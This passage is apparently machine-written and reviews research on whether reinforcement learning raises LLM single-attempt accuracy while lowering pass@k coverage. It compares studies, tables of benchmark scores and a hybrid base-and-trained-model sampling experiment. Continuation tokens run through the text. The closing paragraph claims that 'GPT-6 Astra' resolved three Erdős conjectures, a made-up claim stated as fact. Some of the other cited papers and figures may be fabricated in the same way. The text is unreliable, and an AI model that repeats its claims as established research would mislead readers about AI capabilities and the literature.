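Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this loss by comparing models before and after training at large k. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of maths problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Two trained models with especially strong AIME scores started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also eventually fell behind. Tests on code and on maths problems with images showed the same pattern.

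For Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, training increased the number of problems that the model solved nearly every time and reduced the number that it solved 10% or 20% of the time. It also increased the number that the model never solved.

Some of the base models' late successes could be luck, because a faulty trace can end in the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the AIME 2024 problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound trace for five of six problems, and the trained model did for four of six.

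Lower randomness explains only part of the trained model's loss in pass@k. Raising its temperature until the entropy of its output matched the base model's helped slightly, but its pass@k stayed below the base model's.

They also claim, with weaker evidence, that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. The base model assigns high probability to the trained model's traces, but they measured this on only two AIME problems, with 16 traces each. Distillation had the opposite effect from reinforcement learning. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

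Karan and Du found a similar loss in their 2025 paper *Reasoning with Sampling*. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition maths problems from 49.6% to 78.5%, but the trained model's pass@k flattened out below the base model's. On HumanEval's programming problems, the trained model stayed ahead until k = 16. Karan and Du suggest the loss appears later there because many different programs can solve the same task.

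Power sampling aims to raise single-attempt accuracy without training, by drawing whole traces with probability proportional to the base model's probability raised to the fourth power. It scored 74.8% on the maths problems in a single attempt and matched the base model's pass@k at large k, so a higher pass@1 need not reduce coverage. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, because the base model reached 69.0% when sampled at a lower temperature.

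### A study that found no consistent collapse

Dang and colleagues had already reported that training for reasoning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k, which they called diversity collapse. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this result for k up to 10 in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The table gives the change in pass@1 and then pass@10 from the starting model, in percentage points. AMC is another American school contest, with 40 problems in this set.

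| Trained model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement | +1.5, +1.5 | −1.0, +1.4 | −0.9, +0.4 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement | +2.5, −3.6 | +0.8, +1.2 | +6.3, +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | +9.0, +0.2 | +4.4, +2.2 | +6.1, −1.7 |
| S1.1-7B | Supervised | +5.7, +13.5 | +11.9, +10.4 | +5.8, +9.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent collapse, and that when pass@k falls, pass@1 falls with it. Two of their results don't fit the second claim, because II-Thought on AIME 2024 and DeepScaleR on AMC improved at k = 1 but got worse at k = 10. These losses don't show a collapse, though, since a 3.6-point drop on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 is about one problem.

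The four largest gains from reinforcement learning averaged 6.5 points with one attempt per problem (k = 1) but 0.2 points with ten (k = 10). A gain can shrink like this even if training doesn't narrow the spread of answers, because a starting model that solves most problems within ten attempts has little room to improve.

S1.1-7B was trained to imitate traces derived from DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't test the effect of reinforcement learning. Its gain grew with k on two of the three contests, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

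### How far the range of k explains the disagreement

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, provide data that cover both ranges. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B base models with GRPO and drew 512 traces from each version on each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Pass@k, in per cent:

| k | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
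| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

A study that stopped at k = 10 would find the trained 4B model roughly nine points ahead and no sign of a collapse, but at k = 256 the lead is gone. The two sides can therefore report opposite findings about the same kind of model, and the range of k explains much of their disagreement on AIME.

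Differences in k can't explain all of the disagreement, because Karan and Du's trained model fell behind on the maths problems even at small k. The starting models also differed. Yue and colleagues mostly began from base models, while all three of the reinforcement-learning runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues checked for collapse began from a small DeepSeek model that had already been trained on R1's traces. But starting from a distilled model like this doesn't prevent the loss. Yue and colleagues also tested DeepCoder, a programming model that began the same way, and its starting model still overtook it. A likelier reason for the disagreement is that two of the three runs barely changed the model. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' wider comparison, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks, and training that has little effect on pass@1 is unlikely to narrow the spread.

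Lucky answers may also raise the base models' scores at the largest k. A set of 256 blind guesses at an AIME answer has a 23% chance of including the right one. Few traces are blind guesses, but a model whose wrong answers vary more will reach the right answer by accident more often. The curves in the table are based only on final answers, so they could overstate how many problems the base model can solve without luck.

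### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

To find where the gain comes from, Zhang, Lu and colleagues combined the base model and the trained model in a single trace:

1. Both models read the prompt and the text so far.
2. Each one names its most likely next token.
3. If the two tokens differ, the trace takes the trained model's token.
4. If they match, the base model samples the next token as usual, at a temperature of 0.6.

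The trained model's choice replaced the base model's at about 4% of tokens. In the run with many samples, this hybrid of the two 4B models scored 18.98% at pass@1, compared with 19.77% for the trained model and 10.26% for the base model, so it recovered about 92% of the gain from training. An earlier run with 16 traces per problem gave 90.5%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

At k = 256, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The interval for that difference runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points. The hybrid's 5.9-point lead over the base model could be due to chance. Drawing each whole trace from the trained model 92% of the time and from the base model otherwise gave the same pass@1 as the hybrid, but solved only 61.45% at k = 256, so the hybrid's advantage over this mixture came from combining the models within a trace. The hybrid is more a research tool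 than a practical method, because both models must run at every token.

Replacing one token in twenty-five still means roughly 250 replacements per trace, and early ones affect everything after them. The base model sampled 96% of the text in the hybrid traces, yet they averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined 38 successful traces and found that three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps". The experiment doesn't show how many of the 250 or so replacements mattered.

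The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%. Forcing "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues advise caution about small differences, since the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

The later replacements added another 5.2 points, mostly because of the choice of token. When the trace used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, it scored 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the score to 4.5%, even though the trained model writes the word nearly six times per trace.

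One 2025 AIME problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, and the pair (0, 0) belongs to both. The base model solved the problem in none of its 16 attempts, the hybrid in 10 and the trained model in 15. In one hybrid trace, the base model had added 51 and 67 to get 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, and was about to start a new heading. The trained model supplied the token "Wait" instead. The trace then continued with a check for overlap, written mostly by the base model, that found the shared pair and led to the correct answer, 117.

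This resembles the forking points that researchers find by resampling. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on measures of the base model's confidence, such as next-token entropy. It identified the positions where training had changed the probabilities most, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. So the base model tends to be unsure where training has changed it most, but its uncertainty doesn't indicate which token to choose.

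The trained model's accuracy therefore doesn't require its narrower coverage. Changing its temperature didn't restore the lost coverage, since pass@256 was lower at both 0.4 and 0.8 than at 0.6. The hybrid's results don't prove that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning paths, because the hybrid is a different system from either model and 256 attempts can't reveal every path a model might take.

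### Fewer openings but nearly as many answers

In the run with 16 traces per problem, Zhang, Lu and colleagues also counted how many different openings (the first 300 characters of a trace) and final answers each 4B model produced.

| | Base | Trained | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different openings | 15.6 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Different final answers | 9.42 | 7.98 | 8.82 |

Training cut the variety of openings by 80% but the variety of answers by only 15%. On these hard problems, the trained model still gave about eight different answers in 16 attempts. A drop in the number of distinct openings is therefore a poor measure of how much more consistent the answers have become.

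The number of distinct answers fell partly because the trained model was right more often, and correct traces all share one answer. Based on the pass rates, the base model averaged about 14.4 wrong traces per problem and the trained model 12.9. Excluding the correct answer, there were about 0.63 distinct answers per wrong trace before training and 0.59 after. The wrong answers became slightly more alike, but they were still far less uniform than the openings.

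The voting results suggest the same. Averaged over the four contest years, a majority vote of 16 traces raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 16.7% and the trained model's from 19.3% to 25.8%. Both models gained about six and a half points, so training had not removed the disagreement that voting depends on.

These counts alone don't show how much the answer entropy fell. If 16 traces give eight different answers, the entropy can be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.0 bits, depending on how evenly the traces are spread across the answers. For nine different answers, the range is 2.5 to 3.1 bits, which overlaps the range for eight.

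### What a narrower spread could mean

**More reliable derivation** would lower answer entropy without lowering pass@k at any k. In the earlier example of a 30-step problem, raising the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 99.5% would raise the share of traces with no errors from 55% to 86%. This may well describe the problems that a trained model solves nearly every time, but it can't explain the problems that a base model solves and its trained version doesn't.

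With **earlier commitment**, the prompt or the first few sentences would do more to determine the answer, whether right or wrong. Instruction tuning seems to have this effect in small models. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B's traces twice as long and increased its use of "Wait" from 0.3 to 5.7 times per trace, which suggests more reconsideration. But a model can also write doubts after its answer has stopped changing, so these changes don't settle whether it commits earlier. Researchers could test this by cutting traces from the base and trained versions at the same points, resampling the rest, and comparing how soon the continuations agree.

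**Less exploration** would mean that the model no longer tries methods that seldom work. Its answers might stay varied but no longer include the correct one. This explanation fits the extra problems that Yue and colleagues' trained models never solved, and also the hybrid's higher pass@256. Counting the different methods in a model's traces would test it more directly.

Pass@k can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't record which wrong answers a model gives. If a trained model fails a problem in all 256 attempts, early commitment would produce the same wrong answer every time, while losing a method could produce one wrong answer or many.

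The dispute now extends to training that presents problems in a planned order. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues' claim for this kind of training. Most of the measurements above come from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra, a larger system, resolved three of the Erdős conjectures on some attempts but not on others, so its training has not eliminated variation. Measuring how much training narrowed the spread of its answers would require running its base model on the same problems, which outside researchers can't do.
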